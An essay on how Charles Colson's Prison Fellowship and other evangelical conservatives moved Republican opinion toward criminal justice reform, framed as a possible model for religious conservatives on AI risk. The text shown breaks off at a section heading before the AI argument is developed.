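# Faith-based conservatives in criminal justice reform, and the case for a similar path on AI risk

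## Prison Fellowship and the politics of crime it entered

Prison Fellowship is an American Christian organisation that works with prisoners, former prisoners and their families, and lobbies for changes in criminal justice. Charles Colson, a former aide to President Richard Nixon, founded it in 1976 after serving a prison sentence. Colson and a small circle of evangelical and Catholic conservatives argued that people in prison can find redemption and that punishment should leave room for it. For many years most conservatives considered the idea eccentric. By the 2010s prominent Republicans were calling for fewer prisoners and more help for people leaving prison, and working with liberals who supported similar policies for other reasons. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, call this kind of alliance "transpartisan", meaning that left and right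 agree on a policy without giving up their own beliefs or moving to the centre.

Religious conservatives, meaning people on the political right whose policy views rest openly on faith, have begun to speak about artificial intelligence. The prison case is a precedent for how they can shift opinion on their own side. It is an open question whether moral and religious arguments could also shift conservative opinion on AI risk (large-scale harm from advanced AI, above all from systems that people can no longer correct or stop).

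### Evangelicals and the Republican Party

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and the duty to spread the faith. They include Southern Baptists, Pentecostals and members of thousands of independent congregations, so surveys identify them by self-description, denomination or belief, and the totals vary with the method. National exit polls ask voters whether they are "born-again or evangelical" and usually report white respondents separately, because Black Protestants with much the same beliefs mostly vote Democratic.

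On that measure, white evangelicals have made up roughly a quarter of voters in presidential elections since 2004, and between three-quarters and four-fifths of them have voted Republican each time. They therefore cast about two in five Republican votes. They have even more influence in the party's primaries, and have usually been a majority of participants in the early contests in Iowa and South Carolina. A Republican who loses their support is unlikely to win the nomination, let alone the presidency.

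White evangelicals were less closely tied to the Republican Party when Colson started. Many voted in 1976 for Jimmy Carter, a Democrat and a born-again Baptist, and their lasting move to the Republicans came with Ronald Reagan in 1980. But many evangelical leaders had already taken the position on crime that Republicans were adopting as their own.

### How crime became a party contest

In tough-on-crime politics, the two parties competed to promise longer sentences and more prisons. This competition was strongest from the 1970s to the 1990s and responded to a real increase in crime. The homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980. The FBI's count of all violent crime rose from about 160 offences per 100,000 people in 1960 to about 760 in 1991, though some of that increase probably came from fuller reporting.

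Dagan and Teles add a partisan motive. Since the New Deal of the 1930s, voters had seen the Democrats as the party of the working and middle classes, and Republicans needed another line of conflict to break the Democratic majority. They found one in the 1960s, when civil rights, campus protest, feminism and urban riots fed a feeling that the country's elites would no longer enforce social order. Conservative politicians promised to restore it, in racially tinged language that conflated protest with violence and welfare with crime.

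This worked well enough that Democrats copied it. By the 1980s liberals in Congress were supporting harsh drug laws. In the 1988 presidential campaign Republicans attacked Michael Dukakis, the Democrat, over Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who had committed a rape while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. Four years later Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, flew home during his own presidential campaign for the execution of a mentally disabled killer. In 1994 Clinton and the Democrats in Congress passed a sweeping crime bill, and Joe Biden, then a senator, said the aim was to "lock Willie Horton up in jail".

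The Justice Department counted just under 200,000 people in state and federal prisons in the early 1970s and about 1.6 million in 2009. (Dagan and Teles give 2.3 million, a figure that probably includes local jails.) Violent crime began falling in the early 1990s and was down to about 400 offences per 100,000 people by 2010, but the prison population kept growing for most of those two decades. Defenders of long sentences replied that crime fell because so many people were in prison. Most criminologists think imprisonment contributed to the decline but disagree about how much. By the early 2000s few voters named crime as the country's main problem, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 terrorism replaced it as the leading worry about safety at home.

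### Evangelical leaders and law and order

Evangelicals only later became champions of prison. Billy Graham, the most famous evangelist of the period, preached about crime and juvenile delinquency from the late 1940s, but he treated them as signs of sin, which conversion would cure. His ministry even made films about notorious criminals who had found Jesus at its rallies, according to Christianity Today's *Share the Gospel with Prisoners. Then Apply It to the System*, a review of Aaron Griffith's history of evangelicals and punishment. This view of crime had little to do with courts or sentences.

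J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, gave the same audience a policeman's version. The editors of Christianity Today, the magazine Graham had founded to speak for the movement, sought out articles by Hoover and published the first in 1958. In it he reported that major crimes had risen 9.1 per cent in a year and that people under 18 accounted for more than half of all arrests for robbery, car theft, burglary and larceny. As remedies he proposed family worship, Bible reading and ministers who made time for the young, and he did not ask for new laws or longer sentences.

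The tone hardened over the next few years. A 1961 essay called crime and communism "twin menaces" produced by materialism. The FBI reprinted Hoover's religious essays under its own seal and sent them to churches, and some preachers read them word for word on Sundays, according to Religion News Service, citing a book by the historian Lerone Martin. By 1962 Christianity Today was printing Hoover's view that disrespect for law and order was "a tragic moral illness" and that city streets had become "jungles of terror".

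Scholars disagree about how far the editors shared Hoover's politics. Martin sees a joint project of white Christian nationalism. Daniel Silliman, a historian who reviewed Martin's book for Christianity Today in 2023, thinks the evidence suggests only that a powerful man told ministers the nation's fate depended on them, and they enjoyed hearing it. Silliman's reading fits the 1958 article better, since so much of the article praises the clergy. But the editors' motive may not have mattered much to subscribers, since in either case their own magazine presented the head of the FBI as a moral teacher.

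Graham began to say that the country needed law and order in the 1960s. In Word&Way's *How Law-and-Order Evangelicals Helped Shape Today’s Criminal Justice System*, Griffith attributes the change to that decade's protests and the uprisings in Watts, Newark and Detroit, after which Graham also grew comfortable with Nixon. Graham preached at the White House on the first Sunday of Nixon's presidency in 1969. David Wilkerson, a minister known for converting members of New York street gangs, also came to favour tougher drug laws. Griffith was surprised to find that many evangelicals saw more policing as a kindness to law-abiding Black neighbourhoods.

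Some Black evangelicals disagreed and faced a backlash. In the early 1970s Tom Skinner, the most prominent of them, tried to draw white evangelicals' attention to racial injustice in the prisons. Moody Bible Institute dropped his radio programme, and the director of the National Association of Evangelicals criticised him.

That association, the movement's main umbrella body, also took a formal position on executions after the Supreme Court struck down most state death penalty laws in 1972. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Capital Punishment 1973* (1973), a six-sentence resolution, links the end of executions to a rise in murders and asks Congress and the states to bring the death penalty back. The crimes it lists include premeditated murder, the killing of a police officer or guard, hijacking, and kidnapping in which someone suffers physical harm, so it covers some cases where nobody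 died. It also asks for safeguards against "any inequities". Other conservative Protestants agreed. In 1976 the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod declared capital punishment to be in accord with Scripture, according to the Pew Research Center. The National Association of Evangelicals did not affirm evangelical opponents of the death penalty alongside its supporters until *Capital Punishment* (2015).

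### Colson and the founding of Prison Fellowship

Colson, born in 1931, was special counsel to Nixon, whose presidency Graham had supported. He was known as the president's "hatchet man", and prosecutors accused him of arranging a burglary to obtain the psychiatric records of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. In 1973, as the Watergate scandal threatened the administration, Colson became a born-again Christian. The next year he pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and served seven months in federal prison.

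In a story from those months in Prison Fellowship's newspaper for inmates (Bender 2026), a prisoner named Archie shouts at Colson that big shots always promise to remember the men inside and then forget them once they are out. Colson resolved to prove him wrong. He was running seminars and Bible studies for Christian prisoners by 1975, according to the archives of Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, and on August 9, 1976, two years to the day after Nixon resigned, he filed the papers to incorporate Prison Fellowship. Colson contributed $77,000 of the first year's $85,000 budget and more than half of the second year's, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Prison Fellowship*.

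At first the work was almost entirely evangelism, but the state of the prisons changed that. In 1979 Colson visited the state penitentiary at Walla Walla, Washington, where men in solitary confinement were living with human waste and rotting food that the warden would not clear away. Colson promised to lobby the state legislature, did so, and won. He then took up alternatives to prison for people convicted of nonviolent crimes, and restorative justice, an approach in which offenders answer to their victims, make repayment and return to the community.

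In 1983 Colson set up a separate policy arm, Justice Fellowship. Sanders (2012) explains in *Justice Fellowship Remembers Chuck Colson* that Colson had come to think someone had to correct injustices in the system that held prisoners, besides changing the prisoners themselves. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had also been to prison, later ran it. Justice Fellowship has since become Prison Fellowship's in-house advocacy team. Colson died on April 21, 2012, aged 80.

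### What the organisation does today

In testimony to Congress, Prison Fellowship (2025) described the main programmes it now runs. In Grow, trained church volunteers teach a course on Christian principles twice a week for a year. The Academy is a more intensive year-long programme in which staff and volunteers mentor participants who have chosen to join, and work through a set of "Values of Good Citizenship" drawn from the Bible. Warden Exchange had trained over 680 prison managers by 2025. Angel Tree, which began in 1982, delivers Christmas presents to prisoners' children in the parent's name. More than 4,000 churches take part, according to ChurchLeaders' *How Prison Fellowship’s Angel Tree Program Helped an Incarcerated Father*.

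According to the same testimony, the organisation reaches more than 600,000 prisoners a year in over 1,200 prisons across all 50 states, along with 271,000 children, and private donors pay for all of its work inside prisons. Excellence in Giving's *Prison Fellowship*, a charity evaluator's profile updated in the 2026 financial year, lists $68.4 million in spending, 287 staff and 7,653 volunteers.

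The annual figure of 600,000 covers events as well as courses. Prison Fellowship's own fifty-year totals for sustained programmes are far smaller, at about 350,000 people in a Bible study or Grow and some 16,000 in the Academy in state prisons. Most of the people in the annual count must therefore have had lighter contact, such as an afternoon event in the prison yard. The organisation has also not grown on every measure. Moll (2006) reported 24,531 volunteers working in 1,604 American prisons in 2005. Unless the counting method has changed, Prison Fellowship has lost about two-thirds of its volunteers since then.

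Prison Fellowship still has high public standing. In June 2026 the Academy opened in a federal prison at El Reno, Oklahoma, with senior officials at the ribbon-cutting (Federal Bureau of Prisons, *BOP Celebrates Launch of Evidence-Based Academy*, 2026). Every April the organisation leads Second Chance Month, a campaign about the legal barriers that people with criminal records face after release. Prison Fellowship (2026) counts more than 1,100 churches and other partners in the campaign, and presidents of both parties have issued proclamations supporting it. In the autumn the Senate passed a resolution for the organisation's fiftieth anniversary, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican (The Christian Post, *Senate honors Prison Fellowship's 50 years of pointing prisoners to Christ*, 2026).

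### Punishers and critics in the same pews

The Christianity Today review points out that Colson's ministries depended on a close alliance with law-and-order evangelicals and with some of the politicians who had helped build the system that troubled him. He did not lead a dissenting wing of Christians who had never wanted the prisons, which would have been easier to explain. Griffith's explanation is that evangelicals saw prison as a place of both law and grace, where sinners get what they deserve and may also be saved.

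Evangelicals gave more time to prison ministry in the late twentieth century than any other Christian group, and many of them came from churches whose leaders had called for order and the death penalty. Volunteers who had assumed that everyone in prison belonged there got to know prisoners and saw the conditions for themselves. Many of the conservatives who later criticized harsh punishment came from the constituency that had backed it in the 1960s and 1970s.

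## The religious argument for changing criminal punishment

Much of Colson's case for reform depends on distinguishing punishment from prison, and he did not ask evangelicals to stop believing in punishment. After he urged a state legislature to adopt alternatives to prison for nonviolent offenders, a bewildered member asked how a fellow conservative could be against punishment. Colson replied in *Let's Admit That Prison is for Punishment* (1985) that he was firmly for it, and that too many people treated punishment and prison as the same thing.

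He and his colleagues made the case piecemeal, in articles, speeches and broadcasts over some thirty years. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. God made every human being in his own image, so every prisoner has a worth that no crime can cancel.
2. A crime wrongs a person and damages the peace of a community, as well as breaking the state's law.
3. The offender chose to commit it and must answer for it.
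4. With God's help, any offender can repent and live differently.
5. Punishment should therefore be in proportion to the wrong, repay the victim where possible, and leave the offender a way back.

Prison Fellowship's *Justice Declaration* contains most of this argument. About 100 Christian leaders had signed it when it appeared in June 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017).

### From belief to policy

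The image of God is the biblical teaching that every human being reflects God and so has worth regardless of ability or conduct. In prison, this most plainly means treating prisoners decently, whether or not they are innocent, sorry or Christian. In *Chuck Colson Influences Prison Reform Even After Death*, Craig DeRoche, then Prison Fellowship's head of advocacy, compared Colson with William Wilberforce, who fought the British slave trade by arguing that Africans bore God's image. Colson used the same idea to campaign for prisoners' religious freedom and protection from sexual assault. Sanders recalls that Justice Fellowship lobbied for the Prison Rape Elimination Act.

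Modern courts treat a crime mainly as an offence against the state, which brings the case and collects any fine. Early criminal justice focused on having offenders make amends to their victims, but the rise of the modern nation shifted the focus to public peace, according to an abstract from NCJRS, the US Justice Department's library on crime. In *Convicted*, Colson and Van Ness (1989) wanted to return the focus to victims by giving them a significant role in the legal process, repayment from the offender and support from the community.

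Prisoners earn little or nothing, which makes it hard for them to repay their victims, so concern for victims leads to alternatives to prison. Prison Fellowship wanted non-dangerous offenders to stay out of prison so they could pay restitution, child support and taxes, according to the Catholic Education Resource Center. Its staff also drafted examples of such sentences, and Kenneth Kantzer reported two of them in Christianity Today's *New Solution to Crisis in Our Prisons* (1983). In one, a bank teller who embezzled $1,500 to pay for music lessons repays $100 a month and spends 200 hours on weekends teaching a music class at the YMCA. In the other, an unemployed janitor who stole welfare cheques from mailboxes must look for work, repay the government once he has a job, and do up to 100 hours of free cleaning for the tenants he robbed and another 100 at a community centre.

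The belief that people are responsible for their actions supports proportionate punishment, neither too harsh nor too lenient. Daily Citizen's *Declarative Justice* describes a woman facing a mandatory minimum of three years in federal prison. In the article, DeRoche asked for punishment in proportion to the damage and added that too little punishment also devalues human dignity. Scholars who do not start from religious premises have reached similar conclusions. According to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Lecture on Human Dignity* (2026), a National Academy panel on the growth of imprisonment reported in 2014 that the country had lost sight of four values: parsimony (punishing no more than necessary), proportionality, citizenship and social justice. The panel's chairman now refers to citizenship as dignity.

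Belief in redemption supports helping prisoners on release and ending lifelong penalties. Conservatives like locking up sinners, Joseph Loconte wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *God's Warden* (2005), but Colson kept reminding them that most prisoners will come out and few are ready. DeRoche complained that society treats a criminal record as "an indelible mark", and pointed to Moses, who killed a man and fled Egypt before he led the Israelites out of it. Signatories of the declaration promised to welcome back people who have "paid their debt to society". A lifelong bar on holding a licence or renting a flat continues the punishment after that debt is paid. A reformer could object to such a bar as disproportionate without knowing whether the person had changed. But some restrictions, such as keeping a convicted embezzler away from other people's money, are more precaution than punishment.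 Judging those means weighing the belief that people can change against evidence about how often they do.

Colson drew the line between violent and nonviolent crime because he thought prison was good for confining dangerous people and not much else. The arguments above don't explain why the line should fall there, since a swindler who ruins fifty pensioners may deserve more punishment than a man who throws one punch in a bar. Colson supported his view with cost figures. In *Why George Bush Should Break His Promise* (Christianity Today, 1989), he put the cost of a maximum-security cell at $80,000 to build and $15,200 a year to run. He also wrote that half of all inmates were in prison for nonviolent offences, and that restitution could cost as little as a tenth as much. Any taxpayer could accept these arguments without being Christian. A sympathetic reviewer at Christian Study Library was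 uneasy about relying on them, and thought Christians should promote the approach because it is right, whether or not it is cheaper.

### Colson's restorative justice

In *Truth, Justice, Peace*, Colson (1998) described restorative justice as centred on a meeting where offender and victim identify the wrong and agree on how the offender will put things right. He faulted both liberals and conservatives for having too narrow an idea of justice. Liberals, he wrote, use the word to mean lifting everyone to the same level, while conservatives use it to mean punishing the guilty.

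Colson found a fuller idea of justice in the Hebrew of the Old Testament. *Tsedeqah*, justice or righteousness, means conforming to a standard, as an accurate weight does. *Shalom*, peace, means right relationships among people and with God. Crime violates the standard and breaks the peace. According to Colson, the judges of ancient Israel required some form of recompense, which vindicated the victim and the law, and made the offender repay the victim between 100 and 500 per cent of the loss. He considered restitution the basic punishment of the Old Testament, as imprisonment is in modern America. The Hebrew words for recompense and restitution are related to *shalom*, which Colson took as a sign that both were meant to restore peace.

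The laws are better evidence than the wordplay, which proves little by itself because related words often come to mean different things. Exodus 22 requires a thief to give back five oxen for a stolen ox and four sheep for a stolen sheep. Christianity Today's *Healing the Victims of Crime* adds the story of King David, who hears that a rich man took a poor man's lamb. David angrily says the man deserves to die, then orders him to give back four sheep.

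Colson's favourite example was Zacchaeus, the dishonest tax collector in Luke's gospel, who meets Jesus, promises to repay four times what he has taken and gives half his wealth to the poor. Jesus reminds the hostile crowd that Zacchaeus is one of them. In the modern version Colson imagined, a lawyer advises Zacchaeus to plead not guilty, the court argues over whether Jesus must testify, Zacchaeus goes to prison for years and the victims get nothing. The story is an incomplete model for courts because Zacchaeus volunteered to make amends, and most of the people judges deal with have not.

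Restorative justice is older than Prison Fellowship, though Colson said in BreakPoint's *Ming Vases and Baseball Gloves* (2002), a radio commentary, that the organization had pioneered it. McCarty's *Restorative Justice* traces the movement to several sources, including Indigenous peacemaking circles and Mennonite work in criminal justice. In 1974, two years before Prison Fellowship was founded, a Mennonite probation officer in Ontario persuaded a judge to send two young vandals to meet their victims and repay them.

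Mennonites belong to a pacifist Protestant tradition, and many of them want restoration to replace retribution. *A Theology for Restorative Justice* (Grimsrud and Zehr, 2002) opens with Tolstoy's claim that people may never deal with one another without love. Study guides from Baylor University (2024) similarly describe God's justice as partly retributive but fundamentally restorative, and say that Christians never need to inflict violent retributive punishment. Colson adopted meetings between victims and offenders and repayment by offenders, but he still supported retribution.

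### How it differed from rehabilitation and from social criticism

Colson rejected the kind of rehabilitation that treats crime as an illness experts can cure. He traced the idea to the Walnut Street jail in Philadelphia, where Quakers confined offenders so that they would repent, and where some of the prisoners went mad. He argued that twentieth-century sociologists then blamed crime on poverty, racism and unemployment, and concluded that society owed the criminal a cure. As evidence of failure, he cited figures from the 1970s in which 74 per cent of former prisoners were rearrested within four years.

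His deeper objection came from an essay by C. S. Lewis, the British writer whose work had helped convert him. Lewis held that to be punished because we deserve it is "to be treated as a human person made in God's image". Treatment, unlike a deserved sentence, has no set end and lasts until the experts are satisfied. In the mid-twentieth century, many American states used open-ended sentences to treat prisoners, and parole boards decided when a prisoner had improved enough to leave.

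Colson called this tradition humanistic, although by his own account Christians had founded it to bring offenders to repentance. In a mostly friendly review of Colson's 2001 book *Justice that Restores*, Hughes criticizes Colson for grouping John Howard, a devout prison reformer, with the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

Colson's hostility to rehabilitation is surprising, because he founded a ministry to change prisoners. He told listeners in BreakPoint's *Preserving the Dignity of Man* (2001) that the object of justice was to balance the scales and not to "create some new person". The two positions are consistent if the state's job is to sentence offenders for what they did and the church's is to try to change who they become, where they accept it. Whether the church's programmes succeed is a question for evidence, not theology. Colson's successors were less strict about the word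 "rehabilitation". DeRoche, who sat on a federal task force named after Colson, welcomed its call for a more "rehabilitative culture" in prisons.

Colson's belief in personal responsibility also separated him from critics who start from race or poverty. "The truth is, we are not deprived, we are depraved," he wrote in *Justice That Restores* (2001), in a passage Northey quotes in a review of the book. He and a critic of racial inequality might oppose the same mandatory sentence for different reasons. The critic would object to its heavier effect on some groups and to the conditions they grew up in, and would then ask for jobs, schools or different policing. Colson would object that the sentence exceeds what the offender deserves and does nothing for the victim, and would then turn to families, churches and conversion.

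Reviewers charged that Colson ignored the social causes of crime, and Publishers Weekly's review of *Justice That Restores* called his choice between blaming individuals and blaming their environment a false dilemma. Northey also objected that Colson worried about street crime in the book but passed over corporate crime such as Enron's, though Colson had written in 1998 of crime "in the suites" as well as in the streets. The tone had changed a little by 2017, when Prison Fellowship and its partners promised to take up the cause of the poor, including fair access to education and the social safety net. Baptist Standard's *Evangelical leaders push for criminal justice reform*, which covered the launch, noted that African Americans were 13 per cent of the population and close to 40 per cent of prisoners.

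### The Christian case for retribution

Other Christians supported the death penalty because they believed people are made in the image of God. *Is Capital Punishment Wrong?*, by Jacob Vellenga, an official of the United Presbyterian Church, set out their view in full. Carl Henry, the theologian who was the first editor of Christianity Today, published it in the magazine in October 1959.

Vellenga begins with Genesis 9, where God tells Noah that whoever sheds a man's blood shall have his own blood shed by man, "for God made man in his own image". On this reading, human life is so valuable that taking it calls for the highest penalty, and a society that settles for less values the victim's life less. Charles (1994), in *Sentiment as Social Justice*, adds that the command to Noah comes before the law of Moses, so Christians cannot dismiss it as a rule for ancient Israel alone.

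Paul leaves punishment to rulers rather than private individuals. In Romans 12 he tells Christians never to avenge themselves, and a few verses later, in Romans 13, he calls the ruler God's servant, who "does not bear the sword in vain" and carries out God's wrath on the wrongdoer. A victim may forgive a thief, but a magistrate who does so gives up a claim that belongs to the victim and to everyone the law protects. Vellenga similarly reads Jesus's words about turning the other cheek as a demand on people's hearts that does not change the law. Charles argues that authorities who refuse to use the sword in effect praise evil.

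Vellenga also answered appeals for mercy. He argued that mercy presupposes that a penalty is due, and that without that admission it is only a lower standard of justice. Christians believe that even God did not overlook sin, since Christ had to die for it. When the thief on the next cross repented, Jesus promised him paradise but did not save him from execution. Vellenga's reply to the objection that an execution cuts off the chance to repent is less convincing. He said that a killer unmoved by a death sentence would not repent in 20 to 50 years of prison either, but this is a guess, and many people do change over decades.

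The article drew many letters, and Henry's magazine followed it with *Capital Punishment and the Bible*, a debate among Yoder, Milligan and Clark. John Howard Yoder, a Mennonite who later influenced Zehr, argued that executions in Genesis 9 atoned for spilled blood and that Christ's death had ended all such killing. He also rejected the idea that the state must still punish those whom God forgives, pointing out that the woman Jesus saved from stoning for adultery had committed a civil crime as well as a sin. Charles Milligan, who taught Christian ethics in Denver, listed other acts for which the Old Testament requires death, including witchcraft and cursing a parent, and asked why Vellenga had quoted only the verses about murder.

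Gordon Clark, a philosopher and contributing editor, wrote the final piece. He granted that Israel's civil code no longer applied but argued that the command to Noah still did. He wrote that one pardoned woman could not support a theory of law, since on that basis no crime would carry any penalty. Yoder had suggested that Paul's sword was only a symbol of judicial authority, and Clark asked what swords are used for. He also remarked that America "might even wisely execute adulterers and pornographers". Patheos' *The Politics of Punishment in Evangelical America* (2021) points out that Henry printed that line. But the view was Clark's, and Henry printed it beside the two essays against execution.

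Clark's argument about Romans 13 is more convincing, since a passage about wrath and a sword can hardly forbid the state to punish. But Paul gives no sentence lengths and does not mention prison. Genesis 9 sets the penalty for murder. The penalty for theft in Exodus is repayment, so a reader who follows Vellenga's method ends up close to Colson's policy. Kantzer reasoned similarly in 1983. He insisted that the first purpose of punishment is justice, not improving the criminal, and then asked Christians to support restitution instead of prison for people who were not dangerous.

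### What forgiveness leaves open

Colson himself came to support the death penalty. He had opposed it for most of his life, because courts make mistakes and he distrusted governments with the power to kill. In *Why I Support Capital Punishment*, he attributes the change partly to an hour on death row with John Wayne Gacy, who had murdered 33 people and showed no remorse. The essay's theology and some of its phrasing are close to Charles's. Colson still thought the system unfair and doubted that executions deterred murder in general. He wanted them only for premeditated murders in which nobody could doubt the offender's guilt.

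The question is harder when the prisoner is less arrogant than Gacy. Colson also wrote that some men on death row were among the most blessed Christian brothers he had known, but by his principles their faith did not cancel their sentences. He wrote that there can be "no mercy where justice is not satisfied" and, like Vellenga, cited the thief on the cross.

If the length of a sentence depends on what the crime deserves, belief in redemption does not change it, and a converted robber serves as many years as an unconverted one. A judge who gave converts shorter sentences would reward people for saying the right words and favour one religion over others. Belief in redemption matters more for how the prison treats both men, whether anyone visits or teaches them, and what the law lets them do after release. It also counts against sentences that offer no chance of release, though Colson did not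 think it always outweighed justice.

The case for shorter sentences therefore has to rest on proportion, which requires a way to judge how much punishment each crime deserves. The Bible sets penalties for murder and theft, but it has nothing comparable for possessing cocaine, a crime with no obvious victim to repay. By the 2000s, drug offenders were about half of all federal prisoners. Two Christians who accept every step of Colson's argument could still disagree by ten years about a dealer's sentence.

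### One burglar, three judges

Colson's 2002 broadcast contains a case that shows how the approaches differ in practice. A teenage gang had been breaking into homes all over a town for months. One of those caught, Stephen Williams, was eighteen, and it was his first arrest. Among the victims was a couple who had lost a Ming vase, a souvenir of a holiday long before. (The FBI counts burglary as a property crime, though some states treat breaking into an occupied home as a violent one.)

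A retributive judge asks what Stephen deserves. The break-ins were deliberate and frightened a whole town, though his age reduces the blame a little. The judge sets a matching sentence, probably in prison, and gives the other gang members the same sentence for the same acts. The judge does not shorten Stephen's sentence because he regrets his crimes or lengthen it because his prospects look poor. The couple see him punished but receive no compensation for the vase.

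A judge who believes in rehabilitation asks why Stephen did it and what would stop him from doing it again. A probation officer looks into his schooling, friends and drug use, and the judge bases the sentence on the findings. It might be counselling, job training and supervision, with the length depending on his progress. This might protect other households better than a jail term would. But a boy from a troubled home could spend longer under supervision than a boy from a stable home who stole the same things, which is close to what Lewis feared. The couple also have little part in the process.

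The real judge, whom Colson calls Nelson, told Stephen that he must be punished but did not send him to prison. Stephen spent every Saturday on community service, such as painting buildings and cleaning parks. He had to get a job and pay most of his wages to the people he had robbed. Nelson also made him sell his own possessions, including a track trophy and his baseball glove, both to help repay them and to teach him how it felt to lose what he valued most. That part of the sentence is retribution, and Colson approved of it. Finally, Stephen had to meet each victim. The couple told him what the vase had meant to them, he bought them a coffee table from an antique shop, and the three became friends.

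Colson did not name the town, and he chose a case that ended well. A few different facts would make it much harder. If Stephen had found no work, the law in Exodus 22 would have required him to be sold to cover the debt. A modern court would have to wait, reduce the debt or jail him, and he might fare worse than a burglar whose parents could pay. If he had felt no remorse, a forced meeting might have hurt the couple a second time. If he had broken into another house a month later, even a judge who shared Colson's views might have decided that he belonged in prison. Colson mentions Stephen's repentance towards the couple but no religious conversion, and a secular court could impose the same sentence on an atheist.

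## How trusted evangelicals recruited other conservatives

Colson argued for restitution and redemption for more than twenty years before many leading Republicans took up the cause. His argument hardly changed in that time, but more well-known conservatives became willing to support reform. They joined a few at a time, often because someone they already trusted had raised the subject.

### Why conservatives listened to Colson

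Evangelicals did not trust Colson on prison reform at first. Many conservative churchgoers suspected that concern for prisoners was liberal politics presented as religion. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Con*, a profile from about 1999, describes a 1970s visit to a conservative Baptist church in Memphis, where Colson spoke about prisoners and prison reform and was received coldly. His research assistant, Michael Cromartie, saw the man in the next seat write that Colson sounded like a "social gospeler", meaning a Christian more interested in changing society than in converting people.

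Colson overcame this partly by agreeing with his audience about nearly everything else. Dagan and Teles stress that he held strictly to conservative evangelical positions on abortion and gay rights. People who had heard him on abortion could not easily dismiss him as a liberal when he talked about prisons. By the late 1990s he had a monthly column in Christianity Today and a daily radio commentary on more than 1,000 outlets. James Dobson, who ran the large radio ministry Focus on the Family, phoned him every few days for advice. When the television preacher Pat Robertson ran for president in 1988, he asked Colson to take over his broadcasts.

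He did break with other evangelicals once, by helping to write "Evangelicals and Catholics Together", a 1994 statement of shared beliefs and concerns. His staff were still getting hate mail about it five years later. But several of the most important people in the prison cause were Catholics, so the friendships behind the statement were useful.

Colson's conversion also helped. It came almost a year before he went to prison, though many people who retell the story say he found God there. According to Nolan and Stirling's *I Was in Prison and You Visited Me*, his new faith led him to drop his claim of innocence and plead guilty. Sceptics at the time thought he wanted a lighter sentence, but that became harder to believe as he kept visiting prisons for decades. He gave the ministry all the income from his books and the $1 million Templeton Prize he won in 1993. He had also written some of Nixon's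 toughest speeches on crime, so he was criticising a position he had once helped to promote.

Dagan and Teles explain Colson's influence with an idea from Yale law professor Dan Kahan. People with strong political commitments tend to ignore evidence that seems to threaten their place in their own group, but they can consider it without feeling disloyal if a respected member of the group vouches for the new position. In Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012), Dagan and Teles call this "identity vouching" and argue that "squishy moderates" cannot do it. A moderate Republican who called for fewer prisoners would only have confirmed conservatives' suspicion that the idea appealed to people who were already half liberal. Colson's support was new information to them because he disagreed with liberals on so much else.

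The theory is plausible, but the history only partly fits it. Libertarians at the Cato Institute and Reason magazine attacked the drug war for years, and mainstream conservatives treated them as eccentrics. Julie Stewart, who had worked at Cato, founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1992 and got Congress to soften federal drug sentences only slightly. This is the closest thing to a comparison case, and it supports Dagan and Teles's theory. But conservatives also treated Colson's views on prison as eccentric for many years. Their trust in him got him a hearing, but results came much later, only after crime had fallen and Republicans had less to gain from the issue.

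Dagan and Teles also describe how environmentalists hoped in vain that evangelicals would take up global warming under the name "creation care". The main conservative evangelical leaders fought the idea because they saw that it would set them against the energy companies on which Republicans depended. Prison reform had no opponent as powerful inside the party, so Colson never had to show that his standing could survive such opposition.

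### What prison visits did to the visitors

Colson first planned to bring prisoners out of prison rather than send churchgoers in. In the mid-1970s the director of the federal prison system agreed to let selected inmates travel to Washington, where they studied the Bible and Christian living in a row house before going back to start prayer groups. Then the warden at Oxford, Wisconsin, refused to let his prisoners go and challenged Prison Fellowship to hold a workshop inside the prison. Colson could have asked the director to overrule the warden, but he accepted the challenge.

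The Oxford workshop went well and became the model. Workshops inside prisons needed local people to follow up, and Colson's best-selling memoir *Born Again* had already prompted thousands of readers to offer help. He toured the country recruiting more as the work spread to state prisons. The programme was meant to change prisoners but, largely because one warden had said no, it also began to bring large numbers of ordinary evangelicals face to face with them.

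Around 1999 the organisation counted nearly 50,000 volunteers, about twice the number Moll reported for 2005. Dagan and Teles think volunteers' contact with prisoners changed how evangelicals saw them more than anything else Colson tried. Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, a Christian lobby group in Washington, told them that churches involved in prison ministry "begin the process of rehumanizing the criminal". He compared this to what the pro-life movement had done for unborn children. Perkins had worked as a prison guard in Louisiana when he was young, which left him doubtful about both prison and jailhouse conversions.

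The Examiner profile describes Jim Harvey, who oversaw 13 prisons in South Carolina. He had been through five riots and supervised 13 executions, and he didn't take prison ministry seriously. He went to a Prison Fellowship concert at a women's prison because he felt obliged to. About 400 women came, and dozens of them spoke, wept and prayed with the volunteers. Harvey said nothing else in his career had affected him the way the concert did, and he later volunteered in the prisons he used to manage.

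All of this evidence is testimony. Nobody seems to have surveyed volunteers before and after their first visits, or compared them with similar churchgoers who did not visit. People who volunteer in prisons are probably already more sympathetic to prisoners than their neighbours are. Harvey's story is stronger evidence than most because he started without that sympathy, but it is only one case.

The available polling doesn't settle the matter. Prison Fellowship commissioned a survey from the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, in October 2019, and MinistryWatch's *Christian Support for Prison, Police & Policy Reform under Pressure* reports some of the results. Among practising evangelicals, 63 per cent said the justice system should give offenders opportunities to make amends to victims and the community, against 33 per cent of all American adults. Fifty-two per cent of the evangelicals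 said justice should aim to restore everyone involved, against 35 per cent of all adults. These large gaps match what Colson taught. But the survey did not measure whether visiting a prison had changed anyone's mind, and Christians believed in forgiveness and making amends long before 1976. Evangelicals were also more likely than other adults to think crime was rising (81 per cent against 60), a belief that usually makes people less open to reform.

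The volunteers' political value is easier to establish. When Pat Nolan arrived in Washington in 1996 to run Justice Fellowship, Colson's policy arm, there were already about 50,000 volunteers and a couple of hundred thousand donors whom he could ask to write to their legislators. Even if the visits had converted nobody, they gave people who already cared about prisoners first-hand experience to describe to a congressman.

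### Pat Nolan, from prison builder to prisoner

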